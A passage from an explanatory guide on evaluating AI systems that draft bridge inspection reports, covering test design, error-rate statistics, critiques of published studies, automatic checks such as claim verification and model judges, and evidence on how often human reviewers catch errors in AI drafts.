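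The test set should include more severe defects and bad photographs than an ordinary month's work would provide. The agency can look for critical findings in its archive, and it can blur or remove photographs on purpose. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) did something similar with scientific figures, blurring selected parts and adding misleading captions. An agency could mislabel bridge photographs in the same way, for example by filing a photograph of Pier 1 under Pier 2. "Cannot tell from this photograph" should count as a correct answer when the reference panel couldn't tell either. The set also needs plenty of sound steel, because otherwise a system that reports cracks everywhere would score well. Campbell and colleagues recommend having more specimens without cracks than with them.

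Assessors should then score each type of error separately and by severity. A single average would count a misspelt street name the same as a missing critical finding. It is better to set the severity of each type before the trial, based on what could happen if the error reached the final report, than to leave it to each assessor. In the battlefield medicine study, the physicians' agreement, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, was 0.80 on whether a label was correct but only 0.27 on how serious an error was. Their average severity scores still rose in step with weights that the researchers had set beforehand. Using another model to score severity is risky unless its scores are checked against people's. In the study of scientific figures, GPT-4o, now an old model, reliably recognised which kinds of visual error were present but scored them as less severe than the human assessors did.

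The agency also has to set the pass and stop limits before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved. Campbell and colleagues outline several possible pass marks for inspectors, which could also work for a drafting system. The simplest requires finding 70% of all cracks, and the average inspector in their study would have failed it. Another rises with crack length, from 50% of cracks under an inch to 80% of those over three inches. A third depends on the type of crack, since a one-inch crack in a critical weld can be more dangerous than a three-inch crack elsewhere. A fourth also counts false alarms. The researchers think they have too little data to settle the numbers. A stop limit can be simpler, and the agency might halt the trial the first time a draft omits a critical finding that was in the notes and the reviewer doesn't notice.

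Once the limits are set, the system can run alongside normal practice, in what hospitals call a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes this as connecting an AI system to the working systems it is meant for without letting it affect patients' care. On the invented bridge, the inspection team would write its report as usual while the drafting system produced its own version from the same files. Only the assessors would see the draft. The trial should reveal practical faults that a tidy test set would miss, such as photographs that fail to upload or notes in an unexpected format. Hospitals have no settled method for agencies to copy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025, with wide differences in how researchers described and justified them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global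 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) also reports a lack of clear guidelines.

A silent trial can't show how reviewers will respond to the drafts, because no reviewer uses them. The last step is therefore to test the person and the system together. The agency could randomly assign some reports to start from an AI draft and others from a blank page, then have assessors score the final versions without knowing which is which. A system that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them in the final report. For example, reviewers might catch three of the four errors in one system's draft but miss both errors in a better system's draft because they are so plausible. The trial should also involve several reviewers. Campbell and colleagues' inspectors found anywhere from 31% to 86% of the same cracks, so the result of a trial with one reviewer could depend heavily on who that reviewer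 was.

### How many reports are enough

Suppose that assessors check $n$ statements and find no errors. This doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the statements are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

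To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agency therefore needs to check about 3,000 statements without finding an error. At 120 statements per report, that is 25 reports. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 11% of reports would contain at least one false statement.

The calculation assumes that one error makes another no more likely, which is doubtful for statements in the same report. A draft that confuses the two piers will get several statements wrong at once. Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if errors in the same report are unrelated and 1 if the statements in a report are either all right or all wrong. With $m$ statements per report, the required number of statements grows by the factor

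$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For $m = 120$ and $\rho = 0.05$, $D$ is 6.95, so the agency needs about 20,850 clean statements, or 174 reports instead of 25. The statements in one report partly repeat the same information about the system, so reading more of them helps less than reading another report.

The table covers cases where the assessors find a few errors and the agency still wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The last column is approximate because the factor $D$ is only a rough correction when errors are this rare.

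| Errors found | Statements needed if independent | Reports if independent | Reports if $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 25 | 174 |
| 1 | 4,744 | 40 | 275 |
| 2 | 6,296 | 53 | 365 |
| 3 | 7,754 | 65 | 450 |

The agency has to choose a row before testing begins. If it plans for zero errors, finds one and keeps adding reports until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

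The value of 0.05 is an assumption. At 0.01 the agency would need about 55 reports, and at 0.2 about 620. A trial that finds no errors can't show which value is right, because it provides no data on how errors cluster. A pilot with a weaker system might give a rough estimate. Alternatively, the agency can count the reports that contain any error. If none of the 174 reports does, the agency can be 95% confident that at most about 1.7% (3/174) of the system's reports contain an error. This limit holds however much errors cluster within a report, but it assumes that the reports are independent of one another.

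A test needs many severe defects to show that a system rarely omits them. If a system mentions all 30 severe defects in its test set, the upper bound on its omission rate is still about 10%. To lower the bound to 1%, the agency needs a test set with about 300 severe defects, and the system must mention them all. Collecting that many from ordinary reports would be slow, because only 6.7% of US bridges are in poor condition. A random sample of 174 reports would include about 12 poor bridges, and many of those would have no critical finding.

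This is why the agency has to add severe cases on purpose, but then the error rate in the test is no longer the rate to expect in use. Suppose that a system gets 2% of statements wrong on poor bridges and 0.5% on all others. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 1.25%. Weighted by how common the bridges really are, it is

$$0.067 \times 2\% + 0.933 \times 0.5\% \approx 0.6\%$$

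The agency should report both the weighted rate and the separate rate for poor bridges.

Even a small state could feasibly collect 174 ordinary reports. Delaware has roughly 870 bridges, and inspecting each one every two years would produce that many reports in about five months. Checking almost 21,000 statements against the notes and photographs would be harder.

### Why experts' ratings of reasoning do not test facts

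Asking an expert to rate the model's explanations takes much less work. Samsami and Khajehdehi (2026), in *Cognitive Agents for Bridge Inspection Prioritization*, did this and also compared the model's output with later events, which makes their study unusually informative. Their agent is a language model that receives a bridge's inventory record and relevant passages from inspection standards. It returns a priority score from 0 to 100, a recommended inspection interval and a written rationale. They ran it on the 2021 records of 3,365 Connecticut bridges and then looked at the bridges' ratings up to 2025.

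A licensed bridge engineer rated 100 of the rationales from 0 to 3. The engineer gave 79 of them a 3, 19 a 2 and two a 1, for an average of 2.77. The agent's priority scores were much weaker than its rationales. The researchers measured how often a bridge that later deteriorated had received a higher priority score than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The agent's result was 0.471 both for a drop of at least one point in any component and for a drop in the deck rating. It did better for bridges that fell into poor condition, at 0.705, but a simple weighted formula got 0.709. Only about five of the agent's 300 highest-priority bridges became poor, compared with six or seven expected in a random 300 and 12 in the formula's top 300.

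The study shows that a model's explanations can be very good even when it ranks bridges no better than chance. This does not necessarily mean the engineer did a bad job. The engineer was asked to judge whether the reasoning was sound, picked out the main factor and fitted the agent's own score and interval, which an expert can do without knowing what happened to the bridge. Small rating changes are also hard for anyone to predict, because some only reflect a change of inspector.

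An agency that saw only the average of 2.77 would also miss a safety problem. In written comments, the engineer most often objected that the agent gave too little weight to scour, the washing away of riverbed around a bridge's foundations, and recommended intervals that were too long for vulnerable bridges. Scour can make a bridge collapse suddenly.

The same limitation applies to a draft report. Suppose it states, "The leaking joint above Pier 1 has rusted the end of girder 4. Repair the joint before repainting the steel." The joint is above Pier 2, but an expert rating the reasoning might well give it full marks, because the conclusion follows from the stated facts. To find the error, the expert has to check those facts against the notes.

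*Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025) relies on similar ratings. Eight evaluators from outside the research team and two subject experts agreed with the model's reasoning for 68% of the areas it proposed for a closer look, and they rated its defect descriptions 2.48 out of 3. The eight had some basis for judging because they had first read an official inspection report. To assess omissions, however, the researchers asked evaluators whether they believed the model had missed any significant defects, so a defect that the evaluators also overlooked would not appear in the results.

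An agency that wants to use expert ratings can first test the raters. It could change one fact in some of the texts, such as moving a joint from Pier 2 to Pier 1, and see whether those texts get lower ratings. If they don't, the ratings are not evidence that the facts are right.

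## Automatic checks before a person reads the draft

Software can catch some of the errors in a draft before a reviewer opens the file. A trial can't do this, because it only measures how often the drafting system goes wrong on average. The table lists seven automatic checks, roughly from the most to the least reliable. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and an engineer can trace how it got there. Checks further down the table depend more on a model's judgement.

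| Check | Input | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Numbers, units and labels in the draft | A list of broken rules | A wrong value that looks normal |
| Comparison with the last inspection | Both reports, in the same format | Changes to explain, and copied sentences | An error that appears in both reports |
| Links to evidence | A note or photograph number for each statement | Statements without evidence, and evidence without statements | A real photograph that doesn't show the defect |
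| Claim-by-claim verification | Single claims and their sources | "Supported", "contradicted" or "not found" for each claim | A wrong note that the draft copies correctly |
| Repeated generation | The same evidence and question, several times | A score for how much the answers vary | An error that the model makes every time |
| Second model as judge | The draft, ideally with the field record | A list of suspected errors | An error that shows only in a photograph |
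| Confidence limit | A score for each claim, and past drafts that people have checked | A draft without its least certain claims | A false claim with a high score |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a value in the draft with a limit or with another value. For the invented bridge, software can confirm that every rating is a whole number from 0 to 9, that no sentence mentions Pier 3 or girder 6, which do not exist, and that the lengths of girder in good, fair and poor condition add up to 1,200 feet. It can also compare photograph counts and should stop the draft if the inspector sent 60 but the model received 52, because models sometimes describe photographs they did not receive.

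Simple arithmetic catches some measurement errors. For the web of girder 4,

$$t_{\text{remaining}} + t_{\text{lost}} = t_{\text{original}}$$

The original thickness was half an inch and three-eighths of an inch remains, so the loss is one-eighth. If a draft gives three-eighths as both the loss and the remaining thickness, the two add up to three-quarters of an inch instead of half an inch, and the draft fails the check. The software can run this check only if it can read the thicknesses as numbers, which is a good reason to have inspectors enter measurements in a form as well as in dictated notes.

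Rules can also compare a rating with its explanation. According to Darji and Darji's summary of the old Coding Guide, ratings of 5 and 6 go with minor loss of steel, and 3 and 4 with significant loss or cracks in main members. Software can therefore flag a draft that rates the girders 6 and describes "significant section loss". It has to handle negation, since "no significant section loss" contains the same words, and Yasuno's software for extracting damage from descriptions includes a filter for this. But no such rule will catch a 6 that should be a 5, because both ratings fit the same wording.

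### BridgeGuard and the 483 bridges

BridgeGuard (Darji and Darji, August 2026) uses a language model for a job that a fixed rule can do. Its main test is whether a bridge is structurally deficient, which one line of code can decide by checking whether the lowest component rating is 4 or less. BridgeGuard takes five steps and about 18 seconds per bridge to reach the same verdict. In Delaware, it flagged 481 of the 483 bridges labeled "deficient" and none of the other 391.

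The system had two misses. The rule alone would have had none, because Darji and Darji used the same rule to compute the Delaware labels. They acknowledge that this makes the test circular. Since the lookup tool returns the verdict to the model, the system probably failed both times to report an answer its own software had already computed.

Darji and Darji also tested the system with parts removed on 200 Delaware bridges, 113 of them labeled "deficient". A version that searched the guide once and answered in a single pass found 26 of the 113. A version that couldn't search the guide found none. They conclude that the search and the step-by-step procedure are both necessary. That may be true for this language model, but the plain rule classified all 200 bridges correctly without either.

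The labels themselves are a bigger problem. ASCE's figure for Delaware already cast doubt on them. FHWA's *Bridge Condition by Posting Status 2023* (2023), which covers the same year as the labels, also lists 874 bridges in the state, of which 323 are good, 540 fair and only 11 poor. If that table is right, at least 472 of the 483 labels are wrong. Darji and Darji don't mention the discrepancy. A mistake in reading the data file, such as a shifted column, could explain it, but that is a guess.

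The best case for BridgeGuard is that all 11 poor bridges are among the 481 that it flagged. It would then have raised 470 false alarms and correctly passed 393 bridges. Its accuracy against the federal figures would be at most

$$\frac{11 + 393}{874} \approx 46\%$$

and only about 2% of its flags would be right. A program that never flagged anything would score 98.7%. The published 99.77% therefore shows that the model reproduced a rule on the data it received. It is not evidence that BridgeGuard can find Delaware's deficient bridges. Darji and Darji also split the Delaware results into five groups and got stable accuracy across them, but this doesn't help, since every group has the same faulty labels.

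The Texas result is more credible because its labels came from FHWA's own database. BridgeGuard classified all 200 bridges correctly, but the sample was chosen so that half were deficient, a far higher share than normal. Even with no false alarms among the 100 sound bridges, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Among 1,000 typical US bridges, 67 of them poor, that would mean up to 28 false alarms, or nearly 30% of all flags.

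An agency can avoid this kind of mistake by comparing the totals from any check with a published count, which takes about a minute here.

### Quality Guard tests form

Some fixed rules check only how a text is written. Yasuno built Quality Guard, published in May 2026, to filter out bad descriptions of bridge damage before other software turned them into repair priorities. An initial analysis classed 100 of 800 descriptions (12.5%) as low quality: 35 were too short, 27 too long, 24 repetitive and 12 noisy, and in two the model had recognised nothing. The finished version rejected 73 (9.1%), of which 36 were repetitive or incoherent, 35 were too short and two had no image file.

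These rates are a poor measure of the descriptions' quality. Yasuno set the length limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the same 800 descriptions, so about a tenth had to fall outside the limits regardless of quality.

The 727 descriptions that passed the rules then went to a second language model, Swallow-8B, which approved every one. Swallow received the text and some instructions but not the photograph, so it could not check whether the text was true. All 727 descriptions named the main girder, 724 mentioned exposed reinforcement, and 717 mentioned broken-away concrete. The test images were deliberately chosen to show different members and types of damage, so many of these descriptions must have been wrong. Yasuno recognises the pattern as a stock template that the drafting model produced whatever the image showed. The scoring rules then gave all 727 the same middle priority, which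 makes the ranking useless for choosing what to repair.

Accepted descriptions were slightly more similar to the inspector's own text than rejected ones, with median similarity scores of 0.705 and 0.659. This is weak evidence that descriptions in the correct form are also more likely to be accurate. Yasuno notes that the template inflates the similarity score whenever the photograph happens to match it.

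A rule that looks across many drafts would have caught the problem. Software can count how often each member and type of damage appears and compare the counts with earlier inspections. This check would flag 727 descriptions in a row that name the same member, and it doesn't require a language model.

### Comparison with the last inspection

Software can compare the new draft with the previous report, component by component, and list what changed. Some changes are physically implausible, such as a web getting thicker. If girder 4's web measured 5/16 inch two years ago and 3/8 inch now, someone misread a gauge, measured a different spot or forgot to record a repair. Software can also flag sentences that are identical in both reports, such as "Joint at Pier 2 is watertight". An identical sentence may still be true, so the reviewer should check it against this year's evidence.

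Changes in condition ratings are harder to interpret. FHWA's 2001 study implies a standard deviation of about one point between inspectors. If two inspectors rated the same component independently, the difference between their ratings would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 points. Their ratings would then differ by two points or more about 29% of the time, even if the bridge had not changed. Inspectors usually know the last rating, which probably keeps theirs closer to it. Even so, a rule that blocked every change of two points would often block good reports, so it is better to request an explanation for the change.

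The model may also invent a comparison with an earlier inspection. Yasuno observes that models trained on inspection records tend to write phrases such as "since the last inspection" even when they have only one current photograph. Quality Guard accepts these phrases as long as the text also describes current damage, and Yasuno regards them as leftovers from training, not strictly hallucinations. This is too lenient for a report that an engineer will rely on. "The rust has spread since 2024" is a hallucination if the model never saw the 2024 record, and it could make a stable defect look urgent. A simple rule can search for such phrases and require a link to the earlier report.

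### A link from every statement to its evidence

The drafting system can attach the number of a note or photograph to each statement as it writes. Software then checks that the item exists, belongs to this inspection and is the right kind. For example, a thickness should link to a gauge reading, not a photograph. The false statement about a crack on girder 2 would either have no link or link to something a reviewer can open.

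The best automatic check for omissions uses the same links. The software lists every note and photograph that no statement in the draft cites. The list would include the note about the bearing that has rusted solid, but also many harmless items, such as general views of the bridge. It therefore helps if inspectors mark defects when they record them.

Even counting citations helps to spot a broken system. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes automatic tests used to decide whether a new version of a marketing assistant is fit for release. One test measures how many answers cite evidence when they should. In 38 test runs, it identified two badly faulty versions that the other tests would have let through. However, it only detects whether a citation is present, not whether the source supports the answer.

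A more precise link points to part of an image. *Training-Free Tunnel Defect Inspection and Engineering Interpretation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines each defect in a tunnel image and records its type, location, size and severity. The report text comes from these records, so a reviewer can trace a sentence back to an outlined area. But the system assigned the right location to only 80.6% of defects, and only 61.8% of its records were complete. Its crack widths were off by an average of 1.91 mm (about 0.075 inches), which is more than the width of many cracks. A model trained specifically for the task got 93.8% of locations right, with an average width error of 0.98 mm. A reviewer who follows a link still has to judge whether the outline is in the right place.

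### Testing one claim at a time

A sentence can mix true and false claims. Suppose the draft says, "Water from the leaking joint above Pier 1 has thinned the web of girder 4 to 3/8 inch over a length of 14 inches." This contains at least six claims: the joint leaks, it is above Pier 1, the damage is on girder 4, the remaining thickness is 3/8 inch, the damaged length is 14 inches, and the water caused the damage. The notes support five of them. A model that compares the whole sentence with the notes might accept it because nearly everything matches.

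Claim-by-claim verification splits the sentence first. Yasuno briefly describes two published methods. FActScore breaks a long text into single facts and checks each one separately. The share of claims with support is

$$F = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the text}}$$

which is 5/6, or 83%, for the example. The location of the failure matters more than the score, and the output should mark "above Pier 1" and show the note that contradicts it. Chain-of-Verification turns claims into questions, answers them independently and compares the answers with the original text. For this sentence, software would give a model the notes and ask, "Which pier is below the leaking joint?" It is best to leave the draft out of that prompt, since the model might otherwise repeat the draft's answer.

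Splitting the draft into claims can introduce errors. If software separates "It is severely corroded" from the sentence that names the member, the claim no longer identifies what is corroded. The model that compares claims with notes also makes errors, and it is more reliable with a written measurement than with a photograph. The score does not measure omissions, so a draft containing only one true sentence would get 100%.

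### Repeated generation and semantic entropy

Another way to find doubtful claims is to ask the model the same question several times. A model that has read the answer in the notes will usually repeat it, while a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Wording can vary without any change in meaning, so software first groups answers that mean the same thing. A second model can do this by testing whether each answer implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

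$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. (A fuller version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it.)

Suppose the software asks ten times which pier is below the rusted end of girder 4. Seven answers mean Pier 2 and three mean Pier 1. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

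$H$ would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 0.69 if they split five to five. An agency might flag any claim with $H$ above 0.3, but it would have to choose the limit by testing on its own drafts.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the model outputs Pier 1 in 20% of runs and Pier 2 in the rest, all ten answers will be Pier 2 about 11% of the time, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. The greater weakness is that entropy can't reveal an error the model repeats in every run. If a file name wrongly places the photograph at Pier 1, the model may output Pier 1 all ten times, and the entropy will be 0. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that some errors recur in this way. High entropy is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but a claim with low entropy may also be wrong, since low entropy is only weak evidence of truth.

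### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that reads the draft and lists suspected errors. The most favourable evidence comes from hospitals. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3 check 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty, so it raised roughly 490 false alarms. It was less precise about contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, where a quarter of its detections were wrong. The equivalent in a bridge report would be a narrative that doesn't fit its rating.

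Tests with planted errors give similar results, at least in short texts. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025), radiologists put 397 errors into 100 reports. Four models from mid-2024 each found between 73% and 88% of them. On average, they found 88% of the errors in numbers and 70% of the errors of interpretation. Each model also checked 20 clean reports, and there was one false alarm in those 80 checks, although the researchers didn't count suggested improvements as false alarms.

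*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports far worse results with research papers. Two vision-language models reviewed 55 papers containing 145 planted errors and found 12.1% of them. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and text raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy improves" changed to "accuracy degrades".

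Differences between the tasks explain at least part of this gap. Salam and colleagues used reports that averaged about 200 words, and their prompt listed the kinds of error to look for. Alharbi's papers ran to as many as 40 pages, and the ordinary prompt asked for a review rather than a search for errors. The two models were also fairly old. It therefore makes sense to give the judge one section of a bridge report at a time, with the relevant notes and a list of specific errors to find.

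The results on images are more worrying for inspection. Neither of Alharbi's models reliably checked any visual error against the figure that contradicted it, and supplying the figures made detection worse overall. When the models received only text, half of their reviews described figures they hadn't been given. The two radiology studies don't counter this result, because their judges never received the scans. Wang and colleagues state that their method can't detect whether a radiologist overlooked something in the image. A judge with the same limits could flag that the bridge draft places the same joint above two different piers, but it couldn't check whether the crack on girder 2 is real.

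How well model judges agree with people depends heavily on the question. Alharbi used a model to decide whether each review had found a given planted error, a task with an answer key, then rechecked 63 of its decisions and agreed with 92.1% of them. On overall quality, the reviewing models gave every group of papers, including clear rejections, average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. An agency should therefore put little weight on a model judge's score of 8 out of 10 for a draft. In the radiology comparison, Qwen3 found and correctly classified 320 of 335 errors, compared with 152 to 223 for three radiologists. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because an error they noticed but misclassified counted as a miss.

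Model judges and fixed rules tend to find different faults, which is a reason to use both. In 60 cases from the marketing assistant, Maiorano measured agreement of only 0.13 between a model judge and the rule-based tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules caught slow responses and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which don't show in the text, while the judge caught poor content that the rules had passed.

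### Why the judge should come from another family

A company usually trains its models on much the same data, and the models may also share an image encoder. If the drafting model mistakes a rust stain for a crack, a judge model from the same company is more likely than an unrelated one to make the same mistake. Similar training may also lead both models to favour the same plausible wording over "cannot tell".

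Agencies are likely to test judges by planting errors in drafts, which can understate how many of the drafter's own errors a judge misses. If a draft contains $E$ false statements and the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, $qE$ remain. Suppose the judge misses 15% of planted errors. At that rate, an average of 0.6 false statements would remain in a draft that had four. But the drafter's own errors aren't a random selection, and a judge closely related to the drafter might miss 80% of them, leaving 3.2. A better test uses real errors that people found in this drafter's output during the trial.

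There is little direct evidence on how much it matters whether a judge comes from the same model family as the model it checks. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large proposed the planted errors, reviewed the papers and then judged which errors each review had found. It also found more errors than the other reviewer, Qwen2.5-VL. Using Pixtral in all three roles could have contributed to this, or Pixtral may simply be better at finding errors. Alharbi rechecked 63 decisions and agreed with 89.7% of those about Pixtral's reviews and 95.8% of those about Qwen's, but the sample is too small to settle whether the judge favoured its own work. Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, though the two models' training data probably still overlap. A shared model family isn't the only concern, since in Quality Guard a judge from any family would have failed without the photographs.

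### Withholding claims below a confidence limit

A drafting system can also leave out low-confidence claims. Software gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of repeated drafts that contain it, and withholds any claim that scores at or below a limit. If someone simply picks a limit, such as 0.8, nobody knows how many false claims will get through. Conformal filtering instead uses past drafts to set the limit.

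People first check every claim in $n$ past drafts. For each draft $i$, the software records the highest score that any false claim received:

$$r_i = \max\{\,s(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in draft } i\,\}$$

If the draft has no false claims, $r_i$ is 0. The agency then chooses $\alpha$, the share of drafts in which it will tolerate a false claim that passes the filter. The limit $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest value of $r_i$, where

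$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The software keeps only claims with scores above $\tau$.

With 19 past drafts and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the limit $\tau$ is the second-highest of the 19 values. If the two highest are 0.93 and 0.81, $\tau$ is 0.81. A new draft is the twentieth. If it resembles the others, the highest score among its false claims is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In at least 18 cases out of 20, that score is no higher than $\tau$, and the filter removes every false claim. So on average, over many repetitions of this procedure, at least 90% of filtered drafts should contain no false claims.

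Applied to the invented bridge, the filter might give these results:

| Claim | Score | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joint above Pier 2 leaks | 0.97 | Yes | Kept |
| Girder 4's web is 3/8 inch thick | 0.92 | Yes | Kept |
| A bearing has rusted solid | 0.74 | Yes | Withheld |
| Girder 2 has a cracked weld | 0.60 | No | Withheld |

The filter has removed the false crack but also the bearing defect, which is real. Deleting uncertain claims replaces possible hallucinations with possible omissions, which are harder for a reviewer to notice. The software should instead move these claims to a separate list for the reviewer to confirm or reject against the field record.

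The 90% guarantee is also an average over all drafts. Only 6.7% of US bridges are in poor condition, so every draft about a poor bridge could contain a false claim and the guarantee would still hold. The agency would need to set a separate limit for poor bridges, using enough checked drafts about them. It would also need new drafts whenever the model changes, because the old scores might no longer mean the same thing. Stricter limits also require more checking. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the method needs at least 99 past drafts. At 120 statements each, people would have to check nearly 12,000 statements before using the filter.

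## How often people catch errors in AI drafts

Automatic checks will miss some false statements, and the reviewer has to find those. With four false statements in the invented bridge's draft, a reviewer who catches 90% of them would leave 0.4 errors per report on average, and one who catches 30% would leave 2.8. No published experiment seems to measure this rate for practising engineers reviewing AI drafts. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where physicians edit and sign AI-drafted notes, messages and reports. One small study of engineering students also offers some evidence.

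### Engineering students and ChatGPT's mistakes

Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe an exam at Georgia Tech in which students of electric power systems had to find, explain and correct the errors in a ChatGPT solution to a circuit design problem. In spring 2025, the solution came from OpenAI's o1 model and contained three errors. Of the 30 students, 11 found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Across all 30 students, that is 50 of 90 possible catches, or 56%.

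The model's most important error was in its approach. Its arithmetic was mostly right, but the worst case for its design was twice as bad as for the best design. Working independently doesn't help a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, went wrong in the same way and then didn't know how to proceed.

An earlier class had reviewed a GPT-4 solution to a similar problem in 2023. The solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, many of them obvious, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The comparison between the two models, both now old, is imperfect because the classes and problems differed. It still suggests that a better model's errors can be fewer but harder to find.

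The 56% figure may be too high or too low for practising engineers. They know more than students, but these students knew that the solution contained errors, and someone reviewing a real draft doesn't. Asking engineers how well they would do probably wouldn't give a reliable answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) cites a survey of a statics course at Boston University in which 84.2% of students agreed that they could judge whether an AI solution was correct. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the Georgia Tech results, although the students were different. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compares AI-written systems engineering documents with an expert's. It warns that the two look very similar and that the AI versions have serious flaws that could be difficult to detect, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers detect them.

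### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

The most discouraging result for drafted text comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of these drafts, and only one corrected all four.

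Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt medication name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each one, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians therefore made edits but left the error in, so an edited draft has not necessarily been checked. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

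The study is small. The physicians were answering fictitious patients, so they had no memory of a real consultation to compare with the draft, and a mistake could not hurt anyone. Four errors also can't represent everything a model gets wrong.

Reviewers seem to have done much better in a study from an emergency department in Seoul, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025). Six physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases. An audit of the drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

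That is a catch rate of 83%, but it is based on one error. Even if the six physicians were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that error would run from about 36% to almost 100%. The physicians also had an unusual advantage, because they had finished writing their own notes on the same 50 cases only an hour before the editing session. They were in a similar position to a team leader who has just returned from the bridge.

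Human review seems to work well on dictated text. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper doesn't specify who checked the notes or how long they took. Speech recognition errors may also be easier to spot, since a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. But some errors do make sense, as when one system, in a separate test, changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The finding on human review is most relevant to products that tidy an inspector's dictation, and less relevant to systems that write from photographs.

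The nearest medical comparison for drafts based on images is *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). Three readers, a certified radiologist and two trainees, wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

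Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors the readers caught, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 30 reports that started from drafts had about eight significant errors in their final versions. If about 15 of those drafts had at least one planted error, and all the planted errors were significant, the readers must have removed at least seven of 15. The share could be much higher, because many drafts may have had two or three errors and the readers may have introduced some of the final errors themselves. This is encouraging, but three readers are too few to show that drafts are safe, and four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

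*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician summaries after residents had edited both. The residents had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary, without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs. They found less invented or wrong content in the human summary in 26% of comparisons, less in the AI summary in 9.5%, and no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the AI summaries were more complete. The AI drafts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a current model would probably invent less. The residents' short editing time may have affected the results as much as the models did.

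### Radiologists and false suggestions

Other experiments test how experts judge images shown with wrong AI suggestions, a task similar to checking a draft that calls a rust stain a crack. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, recounts the best-known example, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

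| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

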